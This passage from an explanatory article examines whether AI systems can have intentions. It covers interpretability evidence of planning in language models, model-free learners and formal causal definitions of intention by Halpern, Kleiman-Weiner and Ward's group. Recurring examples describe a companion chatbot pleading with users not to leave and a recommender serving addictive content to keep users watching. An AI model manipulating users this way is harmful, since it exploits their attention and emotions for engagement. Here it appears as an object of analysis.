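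Williams calls the overall result mixed. Both candidates help direct what the model does, and they vary in abstraction and in how far ahead they reach. The evidence for planning is strong in the couplet, where a feature for the rhyming sound activates features for suitable words, which resembles reasoning from an end to the means. On some accounts, however, a state has the function of directing action only if evolution or training selected it for doing so. Ordinary next-token training rewards a model for predicting other people's text, so a state that directs the model's own writing may be a by-product. This worry is weaker for a model that has also had reinforcement learning on text it generated itself.

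Williams finds the resemblance weakest in commitment. At the line break, features for "rabbit", "habit" and "grab it" are all active, and all influence what follows. Over ten runs, the model might end seven lines with "rabbit" and the others with something else. Ana cannot intend to spend Saturday both at her mother's and in the hills, but the model seems to keep several endings possible until it writes a word.

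This may rule out less than it appears to. Bratman's player also pursued two incompatible targets, and although she intended to hit neither, she hit one intentionally. The model's rival words might likewise guide purposeful behaviour without being intentions in Bratman's sense. A model can also commit itself by writing, because once it has written "rabbit", every later word depends on it. An agent's notes to itself could likewise serve some of the functions that a stable mental state serves in people, provided the agent still acts on them when a more attractive option comes along. Williams and five co-authors are more positive, concluding in *Artificial Artists and their Intentions* that all three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought necessary for authoring an artwork may arise in at least some generative models.

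### How far ahead the models plan

Researchers in 2026 disagreed about how common this kind of planning is. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning only if a state representing a later word causes the model to produce both that word (forward planning) and earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). Being able to read a future word from the model's activity isn't enough, since one could predict many future outputs of a system that only counted in twos.

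One of their tests asked models from the Qwen-3 family to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The right article is "an", but only because the next word will be "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a", but the 14-billion-parameter model usually got such cases right. Hanna and Ameisen found that features for "accountant" were active before the model produced the article. Setting them to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five improved the answers of models that had failed. But in rhyming couplets, they found forward planning without strong backward planning. Changing the features for the rhyming sound often changed the rhyme, but the words before it did not make the new rhyme more likely.

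Maar and colleagues are more positive, concluding that implicit planning is universal in language models. They tested 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters by altering the internal activity at a single token near the end of a couplet's first line. One model had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing" as its second line. When they steered it towards words ending in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They also took couplets that the models had completed, removed the first line and the final word, and had the models supply that word again. The models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line must have been leading towards it.

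*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) helps explain the disagreement. Ma and Rui ran a model on two opening lines with different rhymes, then copied its internal state at one position from the second run into the first. In Gemma-3-27B, copying the state at the line break produced the second run's rhyme up to 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect, even though a probe could read the coming rhyme there. Those two models kept drawing on the last word of the opening line. Maar and colleagues chose whichever position gave the largest effect, and in many models that was the last word. Changing the activity there may change the word the model is rhyming with rather than a plan it has made. The rhyme still influences the words before it, but only Gemma-3-27B looks much like an agent that has already chosen its rhyme word.

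The models in these three studies are all open, with at most 70 billion parameters. Planning in the Qwen-3 family increased with size, so the negative results may not apply to the largest commercial systems. The positive results are also modest, since the rhyme in Ma and Rui's couplets came on average only eight tokens after the line break. A companion AI's intention to keep its user from leaving would have to last for many replies and use different means as the conversation changed.

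Some researchers have begun to look for goals over longer stretches of behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests the behaviour and analyses the internal states of an agent finding its way across a grid to a target. The agent's performance changed with the difficulty of the task, but held up when the researchers altered the task without making it harder. This is some evidence against the instability that worried Goldstein and Levinstein, though in a very simple environment.

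### Learners with no model of consequences

A model-free reinforcement-learning agent maps observations directly to actions and never learns to predict what its actions will lead to. It therefore can't choose an action by comparing outcomes, and it has no plans in Bratman's sense.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that these agents can act intentionally even though they do not plan. By "intentionality" they mean acting intentionally. They compare the agents' behaviour to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, the fast, intuitive thinking behind most everyday behaviour, as opposed to the slow deliberation of System 2. People often act intentionally out of habit, as when they change gear without thinking about it. If such habitual actions count as intentional, they argue, then intentional action does not require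 planning.

They then apply a definition by the legal philosopher Antony Duff. In his view, someone acts intending to bring about a result if they want the result, believe the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. If training rewarded an agent more for one result than for others, the agent could plausibly count as wanting that result. Training also made the agent more likely to choose actions that made the result more likely. The agent now chooses those actions because of that experience, which could stand in for acting on a belief.

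Ashton and Franklin concede that this may stretch "belief" too far, since an agent with no model does not know that the result is possible. The objection seems serious. An agent might learn to press a lever that both releases a pellet and switches on a lamp, when only the pellet earns a reward. Nothing in its policy of pressing the lever connects the lever with pellets rather than light, and if the pellets stopped, the agent would go on pressing until further training changed the policy. A person who pressed the lever because they believed it released pellets would have a reason to stop on learning that the pellets had run out.

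The comparison with habit also omits how the habit began. Ashton and Franklin rely on the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who argues that a habitual action can be intentional without a conscious intention at the time, but only if the person consciously formed a relevant intention earlier. For example, a driver who now changes gear automatically once consciously decided to learn to drive. A model-free agent never formed such an intention, and someone else chose its reward function.

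Ashton and Franklin suggest another of Duff's tests, which counts an effect as intended if the agent would regard the action as a failure without it. Many agents learn a value function, an estimate of the total reward to expect from a given situation. If that estimate fell sharply when an outcome did not occur, the fall might serve as a kind of disappointment. This is easier to test than a belief, but it shows only that things went worse than the agent estimated, not that the agent acted to bring about the missing outcome. Ashton and Franklin end by suggesting that we may be able to call such agents intentional only if we consider them together with the environment that trained them. On that view, the difference between the pellet and the lamp lies in the training history.

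Developers often fine-tune language models with model-free methods, but the resulting chatbot does not necessarily act purely from habit. "Model-free" describes the training algorithm, and a network trained this way may still represent the consequences of what it writes, as Claude 3.5 Haiku represented a rhyme before reaching it. A companion chatbot rewarded for long sessions could have learnt to plead whenever a user says goodbye, without representing what happens next, or it could have learnt to predict that the user will stay if it pleads, and plead because of that prediction.

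## Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner define intention using utilities and counterfactual comparisons, which Cohen and Levesque's logic lacks. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. The precise definition requires a causal model, a measure of what the agent believes and wants, and a list of alternative actions. It leaves out the commitment that Bratman emphasised, because it concerns a single choice and does not require the agent to stick to it.

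### Causal models and epistemic states

A causal model is a set of variables linked by equations. Suppose a companion app can answer a farewell with a plea (*P* = 1) or a plain goodbye (*P* = 0), and the user then stays (*S* = 1) or leaves (*S* = 0). Whether a plea works depends on the user's mood, a background variable *U* that equals 1 if the user is open to persuasion and 0 otherwise. The equation for *S* is

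*S* = *P* × *U*,

so the user stays only if the app pleads and the user is open to persuasion. Background variables such as *U*, whose values come from outside the model, are called exogenous, and the others endogenous.

The equation works in only one direction, like an assignment in a computer program, as Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) explain in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*. An intervention sets a variable directly, replacing its equation and leaving the others unchanged. Setting *P* to 0 makes *S* equal 0. But setting *S* to 1, as might happen if the user's evening plans fell through, has no effect on *P*, because staying does not cause the plea. We can therefore describe a case where the app says a plain goodbye and the user stays anyway, which is the kind of comparison a test of intention needs.

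The agent's epistemic state consists of probabilities and utilities. The agent assigns a probability to each causal setting, meaning each combination of a causal model with values for its background variables. The app might think it 60% likely that the user is open to persuasion. It could also be unsure of the equations, for example if it suspects that pleas drive some users away. The utility function gives a number to each complete outcome. Let the app gain 10 if the user stays and lose 1 if it pleads. The expected utility of an action *a* is then

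EU(*a*) = Σ Pr(*s*) × *u*(*s*, *a*),

where the sum runs over the causal settings *s*, and *u*(*s*, *a*) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in setting *s*. Pleading yields 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5, and a plain goodbye yields 0.

### From intended actions to intended outcomes

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first define what it is to intend an action. An agent intends *a* if it performs *a*, has at least one alternative, and has no alternative with a higher expected utility:

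EU(*a*) ≥ EU(*a*′) for every available action *a*′.

The app intends its plea, because 5 is more than 0. Someone having an epileptic seizure does not intend it, because they have no alternative. Whether someone intends what they do with a gun to their head depends on whether refusing and dying counts as an available action.

To define intended outcomes, they ask what the agent would gain by doing something else if some of the variables kept the values that *a* would have given them. Let *O* be a set of variables, and write EU(*a*′; *O*ₐ) for the expected utility of doing *a*′ while an intervention holds the variables in *O* at those values. The agent intends to affect *O* by doing *a* if *O* is part (or all) of a set *O*′ that meets two conditions:

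EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a*′; *O*′ₐ) for at least one *a*′ in the reference set, and

EU(*a*) > EU(*a*′; *O*\*ₐ) for every *a*′ in the reference set and every set *O*\* that leaves out some member of *O*′.

The reference set contains the alternatives to be compared with *a*. The first condition requires that, once the variables in *O*′ have the values *a* would give them, some alternative is at least as good as *a*, so the agent has no remaining reason to do *a*. The second condition requires *O*′ to be minimal, with no unnecessary variables.

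In the example, holding *S* at the value the plea would give it means that the user stays in the 60% of cases where the plea would have worked and leaves in the rest. A plain goodbye then yields 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is more than 5. Without the intervention, it yields 0. The app therefore intends to affect whether the user stays.

Now suppose the app gained 10 from writing what a lover in a story would write, and nothing from the user staying. Whether or not the user stayed, pleading would yield 9 and a plain goodbye would yield 0. The app would write the same plea without intending to affect whether the user stayed.

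A further definition is needed because an agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the value it ends up with. A surgeon removes part of a cancer patient's lung, and the patient dies. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore identify the intended value with the best one the agent thinks possible. An agent intends to bring about *O* = *o* by doing *a* if it intends to affect *O*, gives some probability to *a*'s leading to *O* = *o*, and

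EU(*O* ← *o*) ≥ EU(*O* ← *o*\*) for every value *o*\* that it thinks *a* might produce,

where EU(*O* ← *o*) is the expected utility when an intervention sets *O* to *o*. The surgeon intended a cure, and the app intended the user to stay.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that "hopes" is often a better word than "intends" when the best outcome is unlikely. It would be strange to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win $5 million. A hopeful agent may also be happy with less than the best outcome, as a surgeon might be with a ten-year remission. Ward and colleagues object that the best possible value may be one the agent cannot influence.

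### One bomb and two deaths

Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Louis assigns a utility of 100 to Rufus's death, 0 to Sibella's death, and −200 to going to jail. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give no probability of jail. If jail were certain, planting the bomb would have a utility of −100, and Louis would do better not to plant it. Suppose the bomb is sure to kill both people, and Louis expects to go to jail with probability 0.1 if he plants it and not at all otherwise.

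Planting the bomb then yields 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 80. If Rufus were going to die anyway, refraining would yield 100, because Louis would get what he wanted without risking jail. Louis therefore intends Rufus's death. If Sibella alone were going to die anyway, refraining would yield 0, so he would still plant the bomb. Making both deaths certain would also stop him, but making Rufus's death certain is enough, so the set containing both is not minimal, and Sibella's death is a side effect.

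The table gives the expected utilities for this case and for two others in which Louis values each death at 50.

| | Rufus's death worth 100, jail 0.1 | Each death worth 50, jail 0.1 | Each death worth 50, jail 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant the bomb | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refrain, Rufus dies anyway | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Refrain, Sibella dies anyway | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Refrain, both die anyway | 100 | 100 | 100 |

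In the middle column, Louis would still act if either death alone were certain anyway, because 50 is less than 80. A test that considered one outcome at a time would imply that he intends neither death, although he wants both people dead. The definition avoids this result because he would not act if both deaths were certain anyway. The two deaths therefore form a minimal set, and he intends each death as a member of it.

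In the last column, where the probability of jail is 0.3, planting the bomb yields only 40, so making either death certain is enough to stop Louis. Under the definition, he therefore intends Rufus's death and intends Sibella's death, but he does not intend the two together, because the pair is no longer minimal. This is odd, since he now plants the bomb only because it will kill both people. When the probability of jail was 0.1, either death alone would have been worth the risk (50 − 20 = 30), but at 0.3 neither would be (50 − 60 = −10).

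This conflicts with the assumption behind Bratman's linked video games that a player who intends to hit each target must also intend to hit both. It probably matters little in practice, since anyone investigating Louis can ask about each victim separately and get the right answer.

### The reference set

Louis has only two options, so his reference set contains just the one he did not take. When there are more options, someone has to decide which to include. A forerunner of the definition, in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015), in effect compares the agent's choice with every alternative. It defines an intention as a minimal set of foreseen outcomes whose removal from the decision would change the agent's best policy.

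Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show why comparing an action with every alternative can give the wrong result. Daniel, a philanthropist, values each school and each clinic he supports at 1, and any programme costs him 1 in overheads. Programme 1 supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, for a net value of 8. Programme 2 supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, for a net value of 6. Doing nothing has a value of 0. Daniel chooses programme 1, and he seems to intend to help both schools and clinics.

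Suppose the reference set contains both programme 2 and doing nothing. If the 5 schools were going to get their support anyway, programme 2 would yield 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, and Daniel would switch to it. If the 4 clinics were going to get theirs anyway, programme 2 would yield 2 + 4 − 1 = 5 and doing nothing would yield 4, so he would stay with programme 1. The definition therefore implies that he intends to affect only the schools. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, the definition implies that he intends to affect both the schools and the clinics. Doing nothing yields 5 if the schools are supported anyway, 4 if the clinics are, and 9 if both are, and only 9 is at least 8.

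Both answers seem right, but they answer different questions. The schools are the reason Daniel chose programme 1 over programme 2, which would have supported more clinics. Both the schools and the clinics are the reason he spent any money. Another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples supports this reading. A man takes a job that pays $1,000 and will impress his girlfriend, instead of one that pays the same and would please his parents. Compared with not working, he intends to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with the other job, which everyone expected him to take, he intends only to impress her.

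Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the reference set should usually contain a default action, such as doing nothing, and sometimes also what society considers the moral choice. For example, a man can save either George or both Tom and Jim, but saving Tom and Jim would ruin his new shoes. He values each life at 10 and his shoes at 10.5, subtracts 1 for the trouble of either rescue, and saves George. If the only alternative in the reference set is doing nothing, he intends only to save George. If the set also includes saving Tom and Jim, he intends to protect his shoes as well, because he would have saved the two men if the shoes had been safe anyway.

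That is a sensible result, but the option's moral standing seems to be the wrong reason to include it. The man's intentions should not depend on public opinion. A better reason would be that he knew he could save Tom and Jim and was put off by the thought of his shoes.

The choice of reference set can also determine whether an agent counts as having an intention at all. Because the second condition covers the empty set, an agent intends to affect something only if its action is strictly better than every alternative in the reference set. Suppose the toy recommender described by Ward and colleagues shows addictive content, although matching the user's taste would earn it the same reward. If the reference set includes matching the user's taste, the recommender does not intend to affect whether the user watches. It does intend this if the only alternative in the set is showing something the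 user would ignore. A claim about what such a system intends is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the alternatives.

### The trolley and the loop

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. An agent can pull a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one man. If each death counts as −1, pulling the lever yields −1 and not pulling it yields −5. If the five were going to survive anyway, not pulling would yield 0 and the agent would not pull, so the agent intends to save them. If the man were going to die anyway, not pulling would yield −6 and the agent would still pull, so his death is a side effect.

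In a variant called the loop, the side track rejoins the main track before it reaches the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. People tend to find pulling the lever less acceptable in this case. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use one variable for whether the trolley hits the man, one for whether he dies and one for whether the trolley stops in time, with the collision causing both the death and the stop. If the collision were going to happen anyway, the man would die and the five would live whatever the agent did. Not pulling the lever would be as good as pulling it, so the agent intends the trolley to hit the man. If only the man's death were certain, the trolley would still kill the five unless the agent pulled the lever, so the agent does not intend the death. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had reached the same conclusion in 2015.

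The collision counts as intended only because the definition lets an alternative tie with the chosen action. In a shorter conference version of the paper, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require some alternative to become strictly better than the chosen action. The agent would then intend the collision only if pulling the lever had some small drawback, such as the effort it takes. The longer version's condition is better, because whether someone meant to hit a man should not depend on such a drawback.

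The agent intends the death if it serves a purpose. Suppose the track has no loop, but the man on the side track is planning to blow up ten other people. Pulling the lever yields −1 and not pulling it yields −15. If the five were safe anyway, the ten would still die unless the agent pulled the lever. If the man were going to die anyway, the five would still die unless the agent pulled it. Not pulling is as good as pulling only when the man's death and the survival of the five are both certain, so the agent intends both.

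An intention may also include actions the agent has not yet taken. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues imagined a trolley heading towards one person on the main line. A first switch would divert it onto a side track with five people, and a second switch would then divert it onto an empty track before it reached them. Throwing the first switch would be wrong unless the agent also intended to throw the second. Their version of the definition assesses the whole policy, so the later action can be part of the intention. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention for single actions, but note that a strategy could replace the action without changing the framework. Their definition would need this change to cover a companion app that tried to keep its user over many messages.

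### Two accidents

In a story by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a nephew is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Thinking about the plan makes him so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The nephew wanted his uncle dead, and his plan led to the death, but he did not kill him intentionally.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner explain this by what the nephew believed. Suppose he values his uncle's death at 100, would lose 50 by running over a stranger, and thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the pedestrian is his uncle. Running over the pedestrian has an expected utility of about −50, compared with 0 for avoiding him. The nephew therefore did not intend to run over the pedestrian, or to kill his uncle by doing so.

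This explanation works only because the nephew did not know who was in the road. If he had recognised his uncle a moment before losing control, running him over would have had the higher expected utility. The definition would then count it as intended, even though it would still have been an accident.

Davidson's climber knows that letting go will save him, so letting go has the highest expected utility. But the thought of doing it unnerves him so much that his grip fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that by the time his grip failed he had no alternative, and so did not intend to let go. This is the right answer, but it depends on the list of available actions, which the definition takes as an input. We leave "hold on" off that list because we already know that he lost his grip from nerves. The definition does not explain how that differs from deciding to let go, which was Davidson's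 problem.

The list of available actions is also open to dispute for AI systems. A language model running without randomness gives only one reply to each prompt, so one might argue that it never has an alternative. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that agents have choices, and set aside whether anyone in a deterministic world could have done otherwise. On that assumption, determinism does not rule out intention, but someone still has to decide which other replies were available to the model.

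### Which variables to include

Suppose studying for an exam lowers a student's utility by 1 but gets her good grades, which add 10, and the grades get her a job, which adds another 10. Studying yields 19 and not studying yields 0. She seems to intend both the grades and the job. If the grades were certain anyway, the job would follow and not studying would yield 20, so she would not study. The definition therefore implies that she intends the grades. If only the job were certain, not studying would yield 10, and she would still study. The pair of outcomes is not minimal, because making the grades certain is enough to stop her studying, so the definition implies that she does not intend to get the job.

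This result depends on how much the grades matter to her. If they were worth only 0.5, studying would yield 9.5, and she would not study if the job were certain anyway. So she intends the job if and only if the grades alone would not outweigh the effort of studying. Louis also had two sufficient motives when the probability of jail was 0.1, but neither death caused the other, so the definition could treat them as a pair.

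Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve the problem by adding a variable for the student's sense of accomplishment, which the grades cause. Not studying would yield 20 units of utility if the accomplishment and the job were both certain anyway, but 10 if only one were. The two form a minimal set, so she intends both. This works only if the 10 units come from the sense of accomplishment and not from the grades themselves. If the student valued good grades for their own sake, the definition would still imply that she did not intend to get the job.

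The result in the loop case also depends on which variables the model includes. Suppose the model has no separate variable for the collision, and the trolley stops if the man dies. If his death were certain anyway, the trolley would stop without the lever, so under the definition the agent now intends to kill him, even though neither the agent's action nor the track has changed.

Halpern had faced the same difficulty in earlier work on causation. In *Causes and Explanations*, he and the computer scientist Judea Pearl accepted that the choice of a model is ultimately subjective and depends partly on its purpose. But Halpern and Hitchcock point out that only the choice of variables is subjective. Once someone has chosen them, the world determines the equations, which experiments can in principle test.

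We also have reasons to prefer some variables to others. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. In a model with variables only for the two throws and the shattering, both throws count as causes. If the model also has variables for whose rock hit the bottle, only Suzy's throw is a cause. The more detailed model is better because the simple one can't distinguish this story from one in which both rocks hit the bottle together.

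The same reasoning favours using separate variables for the collision and the death in the loop case. With a single variable, the model would represent an agent who would be relieved to see the man survive in the same way as one who would be indifferent. Halpern and Hitchcock also rule out variables whose values are logically related, because some interventions on them would make no sense. A model of the companion app should not have one variable for whether the user stays at all and another for whether the user stays for an hour, since nobody can make a user leave immediately and also stay for an hour.

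Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, proves that as one adds variables to a model, an event can alternate endlessly between being a cause and not being one, even if the relations among the original variables stay the same. This can happen only if the new variables take abnormal values. Under suitable assumptions about what is normal, adding variables can turn a cause into a non-cause but can't turn it back into a cause. That guarantee does not hold for this definition of intention, because adding the student's sense of accomplishment turned an unintended outcome into an intended one.

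It can be appropriate for the intention to depend on the choice of variables, because the model is supposed to represent how the agent sees the situation and so should contain the distinctions the agent makes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest this when they say that the simpler model of the loop suits someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. Two people who pull the same lever can have different intentions because they understand the situation differently. The main danger is that an investigator who does not know how the agent understands the situation will choose the variables that give the answer they expect.

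This danger is serious for the companion app. A model with variables only for the plea and for whether the user stays can't show whether the app intended the anger that De Freitas and colleagues linked to pushy farewells. If the model also has a variable for anger, and the app expects anger to keep the user talking, the app intends the anger as a means. Including that variable would need to be justified by evidence that the app represents the user's anger.

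Adding variables also makes the definition harder to apply. Checking whether an agent intended an action is quick, but checking whether it intended an outcome may require searching every possible set of variables, and 20 variables form more than a million sets. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that the general problem is too hard to solve efficiently, but expect it to be manageable in practice because only a few outcomes usually matter to an agent. They are more concerned that real agents don't have a complete set of probabilities or utilities, that constructing them takes considerable work, and that maximising expected utility may not be the right rule for making decisions.

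## Objections to the definition and the revision by Ward and colleagues

The 2018 definition has two stages. The first identifies the variables an agent intends to affect, and the second takes their intended values to be the best ones the agent thinks possible. Ward and colleagues build on the first stage but reject the second because it can imply that an agent intends an outcome it believes it cannot influence, or that it does not intend the outcome it acted for if a better one was possible.

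### The user who falls asleep

Both problems arise in a variant of their toy recommender. The user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and will watch either the preferred genre or addictive content. But sometimes the user falls asleep with the app on, whatever it is showing, and this is the best outcome for the recommender. Ward and colleagues give no numbers, so suppose this happens with probability 0.2. The recommender gets 3 if the user falls asleep, 1 if the user watches while awake, and 0 if the user leaves.

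The recommender shows addictive content, and the only alternative in its reference set is the genre the user dislikes. Addictive content yields 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, and the disliked genre yields 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Let a single variable record whether the user watches, sleeps or leaves. If this variable were guaranteed to take the value it would have under addictive content, the disliked genre would also yield 1.4, so the recommender intends to affect the variable. Addictive content can lead to watching or sleeping, and sleeping is worth more. The 2018 definition therefore implies that the recommender intends the user to fall asleep, which it cannot influence, and does not intend the user to watch, which is its only reason for showing addictive content.

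A defender of the 2018 definition could blame the choice of variables. If one variable records whether the app stays on and another records whether the user is asleep, the recommender intends to affect only the first, and it intends the app to stay on. This answer is sensible, but it doesn't distinguish a user who kept watching because the content was addictive from one who fell asleep. The app stayed on in both cases, as the recommender intended, but the recommender brought this about only in the first case.

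The second objection also applies when the agent can influence every outcome. Suppose an operation has a 30% chance of complete remission, worth 10, and a 40% chance of a ten-year remission, worth 6. Otherwise the patient dies, and the patient would certainly die without the operation. Under the 2018 definition, the surgeon intends only complete remission, although the ten-year remission accounts for almost half of the operation's expected value. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed part of this problem and suggested "hopes" instead of "intends" for unlikely outcomes such as a lottery win.

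### Fixing outcomes in particular settings

Under the revision, an intended outcome no longer has to be the best possible. Intent instead depends on the settings in which the agent acts to bring the outcome about. A setting gives every background variable a value, which settles everything left to chance.

To explain why settings matter, Ward and colleagues use the case of a spy who sends signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield, which may lie to the east or the west. The spy intends the submarines to go east in the settings where the minefield is in the east, and west in the others. If a signal fails to arrive and the submarines happen to enter the minefield anyway, the spy did not intentionally cause this, because the submarines would have gone there whatever the spy did.

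To represent this, they use a contextual intervention, which fixes a variable in some settings and leaves its usual equation in force in the rest. Suppose the agent follows policy π. For a variable *Y* and a set of settings *w*, the intervention works as follows:

- in settings that belong to *w*, *Y* takes the value it would have under π;
- in all other settings, *Y* takes whatever value its usual equation gives.

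The 2018 definition, by contrast, fixed a variable in every setting at once.

The revised definition also compares whole policies instead of single actions. An agent following π intentionally causes the outcome of a variable *O* in setting *e* if *O* is part (or all) of a set of variables *Y*, each with its own set of settings, such that *e* is among the settings for *O* and

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′; *Y*[π, *W*]) for at least one policy π′ in the reference set.

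Here *W* is the collection of those sets of settings, and *Y*[π, *W*] means that each variable in *Y* has, in its own settings, the value it would have under π. Both the variables and the settings must be minimal, so removing any of them must make the inequality fail. Ward and colleagues call this subjective intention, because the probabilities, utilities and equations are the agent's own. They also give a behavioural version for cases where an observer cannot examine the agent's beliefs.

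The table applies the definition to the recommender.

| Setting | Probability | Addictive content | Disliked genre | Disliked genre, awake users watch anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awake, prefers comedy | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Awake, prefers drama | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Asleep | 0.2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Expected utility | | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

If awake users were going to watch anyway, the disliked genre would be as good as addictive content. If only those who prefer comedy were going to watch anyway, the disliked genre would yield 1.0, which is not enough, so the set must include both awake settings. Adding the third setting, where the user is asleep, changes nothing because a sleeping user leaves the app on no matter what it shows, so minimality excludes that setting. The recommender therefore intentionally causes awake users to watch but does not intentionally cause the app to stay on when the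 user is asleep, which answers both objections.

The revision also gives a better answer about the surgeon. Operating has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 5.4. Not operating would have an expected utility of 3 if only the complete remissions happened anyway, 2.4 if only the ten-year remissions did, and 5.4 if both did. Not operating is as good as operating only when both kinds of remission would happen anyway, so the surgeon intends both. The surgeon does not intend the patient's death, because in the settings where the operation fails, the patient would have died without it too.

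The lottery remains a problem for the revision. Suppose a ticket costs 2 and gives a one-in-a-million chance of a prize worth 5 million. Buying it has an expected value of 5 − 2 = 3, and not buying it has a value of 0. If the buyer were going to receive the prize anyway in the setting where the ticket would have won, not buying would have an expected value of 5. The revision therefore implies that a lucky buyer intentionally causes the win, which sounds even stranger than saying that the buyer intended to win. In *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention*, Beddor and Goldstein hold that one can intend only outcomes one believes to be under one's control. The buyer can influence whether they win but does not control the draw, and the revision requires only influence. Requiring a minimum probability of success could exclude the lottery, but a high minimum would also imply that the surgeon does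 not intend a cure.

The revision concerns outcomes that occur in a setting, so it describes failed attempts only indirectly. If the companion app pleads and the user leaves anyway, the app did not intentionally cause the user to stay in that setting, because the user left. "It tried to keep me talking" can still be true if the app thought another setting was possible in which it would have intentionally caused the user to stay by pleading. More generally, Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intends to affect a variable in the 2018 sense, there is at least one setting in which it intentionally causes that variable's outcome.

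### Causes in the agent's own model

Their main theorem about causation is that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own causal model. Roughly, a decision is an actual cause of an outcome if both occurred and, with some other variables held at their actual values, a different decision would have prevented the outcome. Holding variables fixed is necessary because there can be backup causes. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, but Billy would have thrown one if she hadn't. The bottle would have shattered even without Suzy's throw. But if we hold fixed that Billy did not throw, the bottle would have survived without her throw, so her throw was an actual cause.

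The proof depends on the minimality of the settings. If an outcome is the same under π and π′ in some setting, fixing it there does not improve π′, so a minimal set excludes that setting. In every remaining setting, π′ would have changed the outcome. Ward and colleagues derive the corollary that an agent cannot intentionally cause an outcome in a setting where every policy leads to it. The recommender therefore does not count as intentionally causing the outcome for the sleeping user.

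The theorem concerns what the agent believes, which may differ from what happened. Suppose the companion app believes its pleas persuade users to stay, when they stay because it is raining. In the app's own model, it intentionally causes them to stay. That is reasonable as a claim about its aims, but anyone who blamed the app for a user's lost evening would also have to show that the plea caused the user to stay.

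The revision itself has a problem with backups. Suppose Suzy thinks there is a 50% chance that Billy would throw if she did not. She values the shattering at 10, and throwing costs her 1, so throwing yields 9 and not throwing yields 5. If the bottle were guaranteed to shatter in the setting where Billy would not throw, not throwing would yield 10, which is better than throwing. Guaranteeing the outcome in that setting is enough, so minimality excludes the setting where Billy is ready. The revision therefore implies that if Billy was ready, Suzy did not intentionally cause the bottle to shatter, even though she aimed at it, hit it and wanted it broken. This is hard to accept, since whether she broke the bottle on purpose should not depend on what Billy would have done.

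Another variation is a counterexample to the corollary. Suppose Billy is certain to throw if Suzy does not, and Suzy would lose 5 if he threw, because she wants to keep him out of trouble. Throwing still yields 9, but not throwing now yields 10 − 5 = 5. Not throwing would still yield 5 if only the shattering were certain, and 0 if only Billy's restraint were certain, because nobody would break the bottle. If both were certain, not throwing would yield 10, which is more than throwing yields. The two outcomes therefore form a minimal set, so Suzy intentionally causes the bottle to shatter, although it would have shattered whatever she did.

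This answer seems right, because Suzy threw to break the bottle without Billy's help. The mistake is in the proof, which does not account for cases where fixing one intended outcome changes another. The theorem still holds, because Suzy's throw is an actual cause when we hold Billy's restraint fixed. The corollary holds when the minimal set contains a single variable, as it does for the recommender.

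### Agents that do not choose the best policy

As under the 2018 definition, an agent intentionally causes something only if its policy has a higher expected utility than every policy in the reference set. Suppose a woman takes the bus to work out of habit, although she knows the tram would be better. If the reference set includes the tram, she does not intentionally cause anything by taking the bus, not even her arrival at work. If it includes only staying at home, she does intentionally cause her arrival. The definition can therefore accommodate imperfect agents only if the reference set leaves out the better options.

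For an AI system, this requires knowing which options are better by the system's own standards. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes a system that uses a causal model and would still choose the best policy if its environment changed. They say it is unclear how far language models fit this description. The model-free agents that Ashton and Franklin discuss do not fit it, because they have no model of consequences in which to evaluate the formula.

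*Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions* (Compagno and Zennaro, 2026) does not require agents to act optimally. It represents an agent's action as a function of what would have happened if the agent had not intervened. For example, someone turns on a heater because the room would otherwise be cold. The function can be any deterministic rule, so agents with biases or limited computing power can have intentions too. However, only the form of the rule shows which temperature the person wants, because a person who turned on the heater only when the room was already hot would also be responding to the temperature.

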